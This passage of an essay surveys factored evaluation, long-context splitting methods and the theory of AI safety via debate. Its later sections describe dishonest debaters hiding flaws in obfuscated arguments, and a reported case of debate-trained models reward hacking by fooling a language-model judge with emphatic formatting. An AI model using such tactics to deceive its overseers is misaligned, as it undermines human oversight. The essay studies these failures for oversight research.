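| Pieces of each color | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With voting and lookahead |
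|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The model was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. On those, it usually chose the right move but left out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. In Towers of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which makes copying easier. Taking more votes on the hard moves makes a wrong result more likely. If 60% of calls give the same wrong answer and the rest are right, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and 2% with a lead of ten.

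When the answers for a move disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's lookahead method has the model plan eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. The program discards plans that contradict moves already made and counts votes for the next move among the rest. For 13 pieces of each color, this used nearly five times as much text as ordinary voting. On its hardest move in the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier.

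The smallest steps are not always the most reliable, because a little more context can prevent a mistake that every voter would otherwise make. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so mixing models could make their votes more independent.

Relay players could also start from different programs. All 41 players inherited the same one. If three groups had each written their own, they could have compared their counts of ten-digit numbers, and a group with the bug would have stood out unless the others had made the same mistake.

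## Judging claims about film reviews from short quotations

In an experiment published in January 2020, Ought tested whether a group of people could tell true claims about a film review from false ones. Each person got only a few hundred characters to read, far less than the ten pages of notes that players in the programming relay could leave for the next person.

An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and supporting each one with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

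Each judge saw one step. Some judges read the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. Ought took a percentile of their estimates, such as the median, and passed the step if it was above a threshold. A tree counted as valid only if every step passed.

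Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, they saw the subclaims as well, and the trees averaged 4.2 steps. Ought analyzed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments.

| Depth | Judgments | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 826 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
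| 1 | 344 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1,552 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that they classified correctly. At depth 2, the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, and rejected 14 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%.

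These figures are biased upward because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 falls to 0.55. Ought says its results don't show a significant difference between depths 1 and 2. With 49 trees, the standard error of an accuracy figure is about seven percentage points, and the accuracies at the two depths differ by only four. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read than those at depth 1.

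The quotations did help, since people who saw only the claims guessed 20 out of 51 correctly. But Wei Dai, commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020), found the results inconclusive. He asked whether there had been any follow-up and got no reply in the thread.

### An AND gate with about 32 inputs

In circuit terms, each step is a threshold gate whose inputs are people's opinions, and an AND gate combines the steps. The best setting at depth 2 used the first percentile and a threshold of 23%. A tree had about 32 opinions on average, with seven or eight per step. With so few opinions, the first percentile is almost the lowest one, so nearly anyone who gave an estimate well below 23% could veto the whole tree.

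Under this rule, the judges need to be only slightly better than chance. If each of the 32 people vetoes independently, with a probability of 2.7% for true claims and 9.6% for false ones, then 42% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones pass, which matches what Ought found.

The same rule would not work for much larger trees. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually handle a wider range of claims. With as many subclaims per claim as in the experiment, such a tree would have about 150 steps and 1,100 opinions. At a veto rate of 2.7%, almost no true claim would pass. Using the median makes a veto harder, but with the 75% threshold it gave a precision of only 0.60 and a recall of 0.25.

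### What a short quotation leaves out

At depth 1, a judge saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals, from a review that might be 5,000 characters long. To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The critic meant immature adults, which is clear from details throughout the review but not from any short quotation.

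Length was part of the problem, but so was the requirement that rebuttals be quotations. A sentence such as "One of the activists has finished college" takes about 40 characters, but the judge would have to trust whoever wrote it, or somebody else would have to check it against the review. Ought suggested allowing such rebuttals, each with its own quotations and counter-rebuttals, which would make the trees larger.

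Another claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement was spreading around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the review emphasized the film's politics and that the critic was excited to see the film spread. In fact, the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap between the subclaims and the claim, and the rebutter could not point it out by quoting the review. Overlooked gaps like this helped eight of the nine false claims pass.

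True claims often failed because the evidence was indirect. One review has a paragraph about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck blows out black smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Each sentence alone gives little evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favorable. Ought expects larger trees to help with such cases. Letting one person read the whole paragraph might be simpler, since it takes less than a minute.

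### How much a message has to contain

A judge who hasn't read a passage knows about it only from the messages of people who have. If two versions of the passage produce the same messages, the judge must give both the same verdict. There must therefore be enough possible messages to distinguish all the versions that could require different verdicts.

How long the messages must be depends on the task. If the judge only needs to know how many of 1,000 sentences are favorable, ten bits are enough. But if the passage settles 1,000 yes-or-no facts and the judge must say whether a later passage contradicts any of them, a single message from the first reader, written without knowing what comes later, needs 1,000 bits. If the later passage mentions just one fact, the judge can instead ask about that fact, using ten bits to name it and one for the answer. Sending questions down the tree can therefore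 make the messages sent up much shorter, as long as the judge knows what to ask.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate this loss from two others. They divide a system's score by the best possible score and write the ratio as a product of three factors. The first is the share of the best possible score that the best messages of the permitted kind would preserve. The other two measure mistakes in combining the messages and mistakes by the readers. If each factor is 0.9, the system reaches 73% of the best possible score. Better readers can't improve the first factor.

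Whether a group of readers can answer a question can depend on what each one reports. Suppose each reads one part of a list, and together they must find the second smallest number overall. They can do this reliably if each reports the two smallest numbers in their part, but not if each reports only the smallest. Xu and colleagues had one model write instructions telling the others what to report. On texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting the text helped models from 2024 find numbers, answer questions and write summaries. It did not help them work out which character's name was missing from a film script, because the clues were spread over the whole dialogue.

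### Twenty-five fragments

A review of 5,000 characters splits into 25 fragments of 200 characters each. If each fragment can be judged alone, 25 people are enough. If the meaning may depend on any two fragments together, there are 25 × 24/2 = 300 pairs to check. If it may depend on any three, there are 25 × 24 × 23/6 = 2,300 triples.

| What people check | 25 fragments | 2,500 fragments |
|---|---|---|
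| Each fragment | 25 | 2,500 |
| Each pair | 300 | 3,123,750 |
| Each triple | 2,300 | about 2.6 billion |
| Each fragment, with a running summary | 25 | 2,500 |

Checking the triples in one review takes 38 hours at a minute per check. One person can read the whole review in about five minutes, so dividing it up makes sense only as practice for longer texts.

People can avoid checking combinations of fragments by working in a relay, with each person reading one fragment and updating a running summary, if the summary can stay short. For the paragraph about Ruth, a note such as "four misfortunes so far, all told with sympathy" might be enough. But to find contradictions between any two fragments, the summary might have to include every claim so far, and by the end it could be as long as the text.

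In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) classify tasks by how the number of small checks grows with the number of documents. They also point out that people can sort documents by topic by comparing each new document with one example of each topic found so far. With 25 fragments on four topics, that takes fewer than 100 comparisons, instead of the 300 needed to compare every pair.

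They trained a small language model separately on each of 22 tasks and let it read the documents directly. As the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on tasks where the number of checks grows in proportion to the text, and from 0.851 to 0.511 on tasks where the number of checks grows faster than that. So a network that reads everything at once also has trouble with combinations.

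In another test, they changed the quarter of the layers that normally compare every token with every earlier one. In those layers, tokens in each document could be compared only with others in the same document, while tokens in the question and answer could be compared with those in all the documents. This resembles separate readers reporting to a judge. The change hardly affected scores on the easier group of tasks, but on the harder group it reduced them by an average of 27% at 2,000 tokens and 66% at 32,000.

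### Summaries of summaries

*BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two common ways to summarize a book that is too long to read at once. A model can summarize each part and then merge the summaries in a tree, or it can keep a running summary. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) mainly used the tree. Its model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Each summary was five to ten times shorter than its source. At a factor of seven, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to about 14,000 words, then 2,000, then 300.

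People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them, and they could judge each step without reading the book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. For the final test, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because mistakes accumulated from one step to the next.

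In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, which was given only the passage and some earlier summaries, described it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues worried more generally about themes that build through small details, such as growing love or resentment, when no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary. If 100 such details are each left out of their sections' summaries, the person at the top learns about none of them.

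In this design, information only goes up. The person at the top could instead read the first summary and send down a question such as "List any sign that the sisters resent each other", and the readers would then report details they had left out. But the readers would have to go through the book a second time, and somebody would have to suspect the resentment first.

### Models that call themselves on parts of a text

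Newer systems can choose their own questions. In the method of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, a program stores the text, and a model writes code that looks at parts of it and sends them to further copies of the model or to a smaller one. The stored text is in effect a pointer. This table gives scores out of 100 with GPT-5 at the top:

| Method | Label every line and combine (131,000 tokens) | Find all matching pairs (32,000 tokens) |
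|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Running summary | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without calls to other models | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

A program can go through all pairs of lines with very little computation, so code alone already helps a lot on questions about pairs. The gains from further levels are less certain, since there were only 20 of these questions. The running summary's low score on them is weak evidence against summaries, because GPT-5 could have read the whole text at once. Extra levels did not help a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, on these questions (23.1, 19.0 and 21.1). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in its code, which spread to the calls below.

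Splitting helps most when direct reading begins to fail. In *Oolong* (2025), GPT-5's score on this kind of labeling task fell from 86 at 8,000 tokens to 46 at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 91 to 62. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that recursive calls often did worse than the plain model on texts shorter than about 131,000 tokens.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, compared several methods on tasks that depend on combinations. One task is to find the 15 memos out of 700 that conflict with the others. For example, one memo might say who teaches a course and another when that person teaches, and together they contradict a third. There are about 57 million ways to choose three memos. Another task is to find the five pairs among 200 programs that always give the same output. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, these were the shares of completely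 correct answers and the average costs:

| Method | Conflicting memos | Matching programs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 44% ($1.17) | 44% ($0.78) |
| Recursive calls | 92% ($7.23) | 2% ($7.86) |
| Files and scripts | 100% ($0.58) | 42% ($1.34) |
| Search for similar passages | 6% ($2.77) | 52% ($2.68) |

For the memos, the best method collected the facts in one table and combined them with a script. The table is the common sheet from the chained definitions, and the method cost less than a tenth as much as recursive calls.

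The recursive calls identified each program's purpose and sorted the programs into broad groups. But Pham and colleagues had added many near-copies that behave slightly differently. For instance, one program might count the values above a target, while another also counts values equal to it. A short description such as "counts large values" fits both, so too many candidates were left for the final comparison.

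Training can teach a model to split texts better. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on eight sets of long-text tasks. The model averaged 30.5 when it read the texts directly, 46.1 with recursive calls, and 58.5 with recursive calls after training. On ExpertLongBench, where the texts average only about 31,000 tokens, recursive calls scored lower than direct reading before training (53.1 against 58.2) but higher afterwards (71.2). The model passed work to other calls in 43% of its attempts before training and in 97% afterwards.

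Most of the improvement depended on a stronger model's help with dividing the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 studied each kind of task, worked out a way to divide it, and created practice tasks with different content that could be divided the same way. When Qwen3.8-27B instead practiced by trial and error on short tasks of other kinds, its average rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

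## Debate: checking one gate instead of evaluating the whole circuit

Finding three conflicting memos among 700 can mean searching 57 million combinations, but once somebody names the three, one person can confirm the conflict in a minute. Debate uses this difference by having AI systems do the searching while a person checks only what they point out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in short statements, while a person judges whose statements are more truthful and useful.

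In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels of the image. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) works out how little a judge needs to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the fewest bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, as long as the debater with the right answer plays well. The bits can come from the original input or from what the debaters wrote. The debate can be very long, because the measure counts only the bits the judge reads.

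### Following one route down

Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates, in which any NOT gates apply directly to the input bits. Alice claims the output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1. They start at the output gate and move down one wire at a time. Alice chooses the wire at each AND gate, because an AND gate outputs 0 if either of its inputs is 0. Bob chooses at each OR gate, because an OR gate outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1. When they reach the bottom, the judge reads the bit there. Alice wins if it is 0, and Bob wins if it is 1.

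The player who is right about the output can always make the route end at the same value. Suppose the output is 0. At an AND gate with value 0, at least one input is 0, and Alice picks it. At an OR gate with value 0, both inputs are 0, so Bob's choice makes no difference. The route therefore ends at a 0. If the output is 1, the same argument works for Bob, with AND and OR swapped. The judge reads one bit for each choice and one at the end, which is at most the circuit's depth plus 1.

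For example, the XOR of a and b is (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b). If both bits are 1, the output is 0. Alice picks the right-hand OR gate, and Bob must choose between NOT a and NOT b, which are both 0. The judge reads three bits in total.

The debaters follow only one route through the circuit, so the judge's work doesn't depend on how many routes there are or whether gates share results. By contrast, when people calculated a ten-layer network without sharing results, the 10³⁰ routes below each top unit made the work impossible. The judge's work does still depend on the circuit's depth. If a million gates form a thousand levels, the judge may have to read 1,001 bits.

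### Pointing to one gate

The other proof removes the dependence on depth. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then either accepts or names a gate whose value he claims doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, the value Alice gave it and the values of its inputs, and checks whether they fit the gate's rule. Bob wins if they don't, or if he points out that Alice wrote 1 for the output. Otherwise Alice wins.

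If the output is 0, Alice can write down the true values, and Bob can't find an error. If the output is 1, Alice has to write 0 for it, so at least one of her values is wrong. Bob names the first gate with a wrong value, counting up from the inputs. The values feeding that gate are right, so its value can't follow from them. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, and the gate's value and its two inputs bring the total to log₂ s + 3. For the circuit with a million gates in a thousand levels, that is 23 bits instead of 1,001.

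The ten-layer network did ten million multiplications. If each multiplication and its addition together take about 1,000 Boolean gates, the network is a circuit of 10¹⁰ gates. Naming one gate takes 34 bits, so the judge reads about 37 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit. By the same estimate, the judge would read about 47 bits in a debate about one run of Monroe and Chalmers' chess network, which does 12.8 billion multiplications.

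These figures leave out some of the judge's work. The theorem assumes that the judge knows the circuit, but nobody can remember the wiring of ten billion gates. The judge would have to read about 70 more bits to learn the named gate's type and which two gates feed it. Debate doesn't reduce the total computation. Alice still has to write ten billion values and Bob has to check them, which would take a computer seconds.

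Anyone who trusts that computer can run the circuit on it without a debate, so debate is more useful when the gates are human judgments. In the tree that cousin_it asked about, 1,111,111,111 people work for a day each. Suppose Alice writes down every question and answer in that tree. If her final answer isn't the one the tree would have given, somebody's reply doesn't follow from the replies that person received. Bob can name that person with 31 bits, and a judge can redo that person's work in one day. But Alice and Bob have to predict what every person would say, so each person must act as a fixed gate, giving the same answer on any day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effort required for such human judgments among their open problems.

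### What a judge can decide with a few bits

If a function depends on all n bits of its input, the judge needs to read at least log₂ n bits. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates, and every input bit has to be one of them. For the parity of a million bits, the judge needs to read at least 20 bits, and 23 are enough with a circuit of 999,999 XOR gates. The tree of people needed 111,111 people for the same task, because somebody had to read every bit. Choosing places at random hardly helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

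The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* is

PSPACE/poly = the functions with a debate query complexity of O(log n)

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. People in a tree can solve these problems if they can pass on a whole tape. The "/poly" means that the computer can also use a polynomial amount of extra information, prepared separately for each input length.

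One half of the proof builds on Irving and colleagues' result that, with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE. Without debate, such a judge can settle only problems in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. After the original debate, Alice writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob points to one error in it. If the calculation has nᶜ gates, the judge then reads only c × log₂ n + 3 bits. The other half uses the fact that a judge who reads c × log₂ n bits can look at no more than about nᶜ different places, so the debaters can leave out any round the judge would never read, and a polynomial-size table can describe everything the judge might do.

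So if debate can settle a problem with a polynomial-time judge, it can also settle it with a judge who reads very little. The paper's example of about 20 bits for a million-bit input is close to the minimum and doesn't apply to every problem. If the original judge's calculation takes n³ gates, the proof gives 63 bits for the same input, which is still tiny.

Proving that debate sometimes needs more bits would also be hard. If a problem in NP needed log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would have at least 8n gates. When the paper came out, the best lower bound for any problem in NP was about 5n, although one of the circuit bounds from November 2026 now exceeds 8n for very long inputs.

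### What the theorem takes for granted

Everyone has to agree on the circuit before the debate starts, and the judge must never misread a gate. The debaters also need enough computing power to work out every gate and find any error. An ordinary computer has enough for an explicit circuit of ten billion gates, but probably no machine has enough for the hardest problems in PSPACE.

A debate can confirm that Alice followed the circuit, but not that the circuit gives good answers. If she followed the chess network with reversed signs, she would win the debate even though her move was terrible. To challenge the move itself, Bob would need a circuit that computes whether a move is good, which people didn't have.

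Misreading is a more serious problem in debate than in a tree where mistakes happen at random. Suppose the judge would wrongly side with Bob on one gate in a million. A random check would almost never hit such a gate, but Bob chooses which gate is checked, and a circuit of ten billion gates gives him 10,000 to choose from. A judge could avoid this with AND and OR gates by using a four-row table, but no such table exists for a claim about a film review.

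In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that something like this happened when a team at Google DeepMind trained models to debate solutions to math problems before a language-model judge. Alice proposed a solution and Bob criticized it. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy soon fell. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between peak accuracy without Bob and peak accuracy when training used the correct answers. But Bob also used bold type and capital letters to insist that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. When the team didn't limit the length of his visible criticism, he fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. The limit may also have kept out some good criticism.

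The judge can't be too weak, either. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that the judge had to be above a certain level of ability for debate to do better than advice from one side.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The proofs about gates assume that Alice writes out everything, so Bob can check it line by line. Most arguments that people could follow are too long for that. In a tree with ten subquestions per person, Alice can write down only the ten answers just below the top. Bob picks one he thinks is wrong, Alice gives the ten answers below that one, and so on. For cousin_it's tree, this takes 90 answers instead of a billion. But now Bob has to know which branch contains the mistake before anyone has written that branch out.

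Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often exploit this. They had people debate physics questions before judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. For all the questions they were studying, it seemed possible to support a wrong answer with an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. Both debaters might know that the answer was wrong, but the honest one could only say that each step had a small chance of containing the error.

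For example, suppose x is a 600-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor of x. Bob can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, but to know which range to challenge he would have to find a factor, which could take far too long. Alice doesn't know which range contains a factor either. Writing out the whole argument, one possible factor at a time, would take about 10³⁰⁰ lines.

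Barnes and Christiano also show how to hide a flaw using nothing but logic. To argue for a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can split each of them in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. To defend A, for instance, she picks a statement B and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. After 20 rounds she has 2²⁰ claims, about a million, and exactly one is false. Checking one claim at random would find it about once in a million times.

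In these examples, the judge might notice that the argument looks odd, but the arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano compared them with honest arguments that had around 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. At the bottom of the tree, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which is difficult for anyone.

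One commenter suggested the honest debater could argue that the whole approach is suspicious. The reply was that an expert who has solved many physics problems may be suspicious only because this way of setting one up feels messy. Judges can't check that kind of experience step by step, just as they couldn't have checked why a continued fraction came to Ramanujan's mind.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust debate only for problems in the class MA, where somebody can write out a whole proof and a judge can check it quickly using random choices. Iterated amplification has a similar difficulty, according to a reply under their post. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and it may be impossible to detect this from the result without working through the whole tree.

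### Probabilities instead of objections

One way to avoid hidden flaws is to go back to writing everything out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the right answer can expect a higher payoff even with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that this protocol requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument in that form can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own calculation is short.

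Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for their answers. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that subclaim, and Bob's probabilities for the new parts imply a new probability for it. Alice earns a reward proportional to the change if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses that amount if it is in the opposite direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new probability.

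Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about one point. She can't gain much without showing where his probabilities are wrong, which is as hard for her as finding the flaw would be for him.

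An honest Alice is sure of winning only if she can answer every subquestion correctly and her argument is stable enough. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose a majority of studies decides whether a drug works, and two thirds of them say it does. At least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If all q subclaims of an argument must be true, ρ is q.

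If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep her reward low whether or not her argument is stable, but only on average over many questions. He may also need far more computing power than she does. The bound on his size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the protocol suits only small numbers of them. These guarantees come from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability.

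*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol for the same kind of argument, but with guarantees that hold for every question, not just on average. Alice states an answer to each subquestion. Bob then either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these answers, in which case she loses, or picks one subquestion at random and continues with it. He sets the probabilities so that, if her conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer, and at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her after d levels.

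With 99 subquestions per claim and five levels, the bottom of the tree has about 9.5 billion claims. Catching a false conclusion once takes at most this many debates on average, if the limit on ρ allows the argument:

| How the 99 answers decide the claim | ρ | Debates for five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 66 in favor | about 4 | about 1,000 |
| Majority, with 50 in favor | 50 | 312.5 million |
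| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9.5 billion |

If Bob knew where the flaw was, he could identify it with 34 bits in a single debate. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better than ρᵈ if people can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time.

Many of the trees described so far, including those for film reviews, parity and chained definitions, are of the most sensitive kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a program such as Lean could check such exact arguments, leaving debate to weigh uncertain evidence. That would work for mathematics, but many everyday arguments depend on a single weak step and can't be written in Lean.

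### Whether debaters can learn to win

The theorem about prover-estimator debate shows that a good Bob exists, but not that anyone can train one. Its proof improves Bob's probabilities step by step, and each step uses the true answers, which are unavailable in practice.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for both roles. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's rewards were mostly near zero or negative. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test hidden flaws. Such small models may be unable to split up an argument, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

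*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory of oversight. Earlier work assumes that AI systems can solve problems that are too hard for people to compute, such as those in PSPACE. But an AI runs on a physical computer, which is unlikely to solve the worst cases of such problems. When an AI does well on a problem that is hard in theory, such as predicting how proteins fold, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Its advantage over people is then knowledge, and a theorem about unlimited computing power doesn't show whether debate can teach a model to use that knowledge honestly.

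Lechner and colleagues model debate as a long series of questions. The debaters don't know exactly how the judge decides, and they never see the right answers, only the judge's verdicts. In one example, everybody knows in advance that the answer to every question but one is "no". But for each of these questions, only one of two arguments for "no" is safe from a counterargument, and the debaters can't tell which. If they cooperate, they can ignore the verdicts, always answer "no" and make at most one mistake in total, but if they compete for verdicts, they can be wrong half the time, even if each plays as well as possible against the worst opponent.

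A few wrong verdicts can also cause many mistakes. For any number d, Lechner and colleagues constructed tasks where the best debaters make d mistakes if the judge is always right, and on the order of d × k if the judge is wrong k times. With d = 20 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is 2,000 mistakes, give or take a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer all but k times, the number of mistakes stays close to k when k is large.

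These are specially constructed cases, and nobody knows how often real debates resemble them. In Google DeepMind's experiment, competing debaters did learn something useful, even though they could sometimes fool the judge. The criticism also matters little for the 37-bit result for an explicit circuit, because a computer can play both sides without learning anything. It matters more when the gates are human judgments, because the debaters then have to learn how people would answer, and the verdicts they learn from include those people's mistakes.
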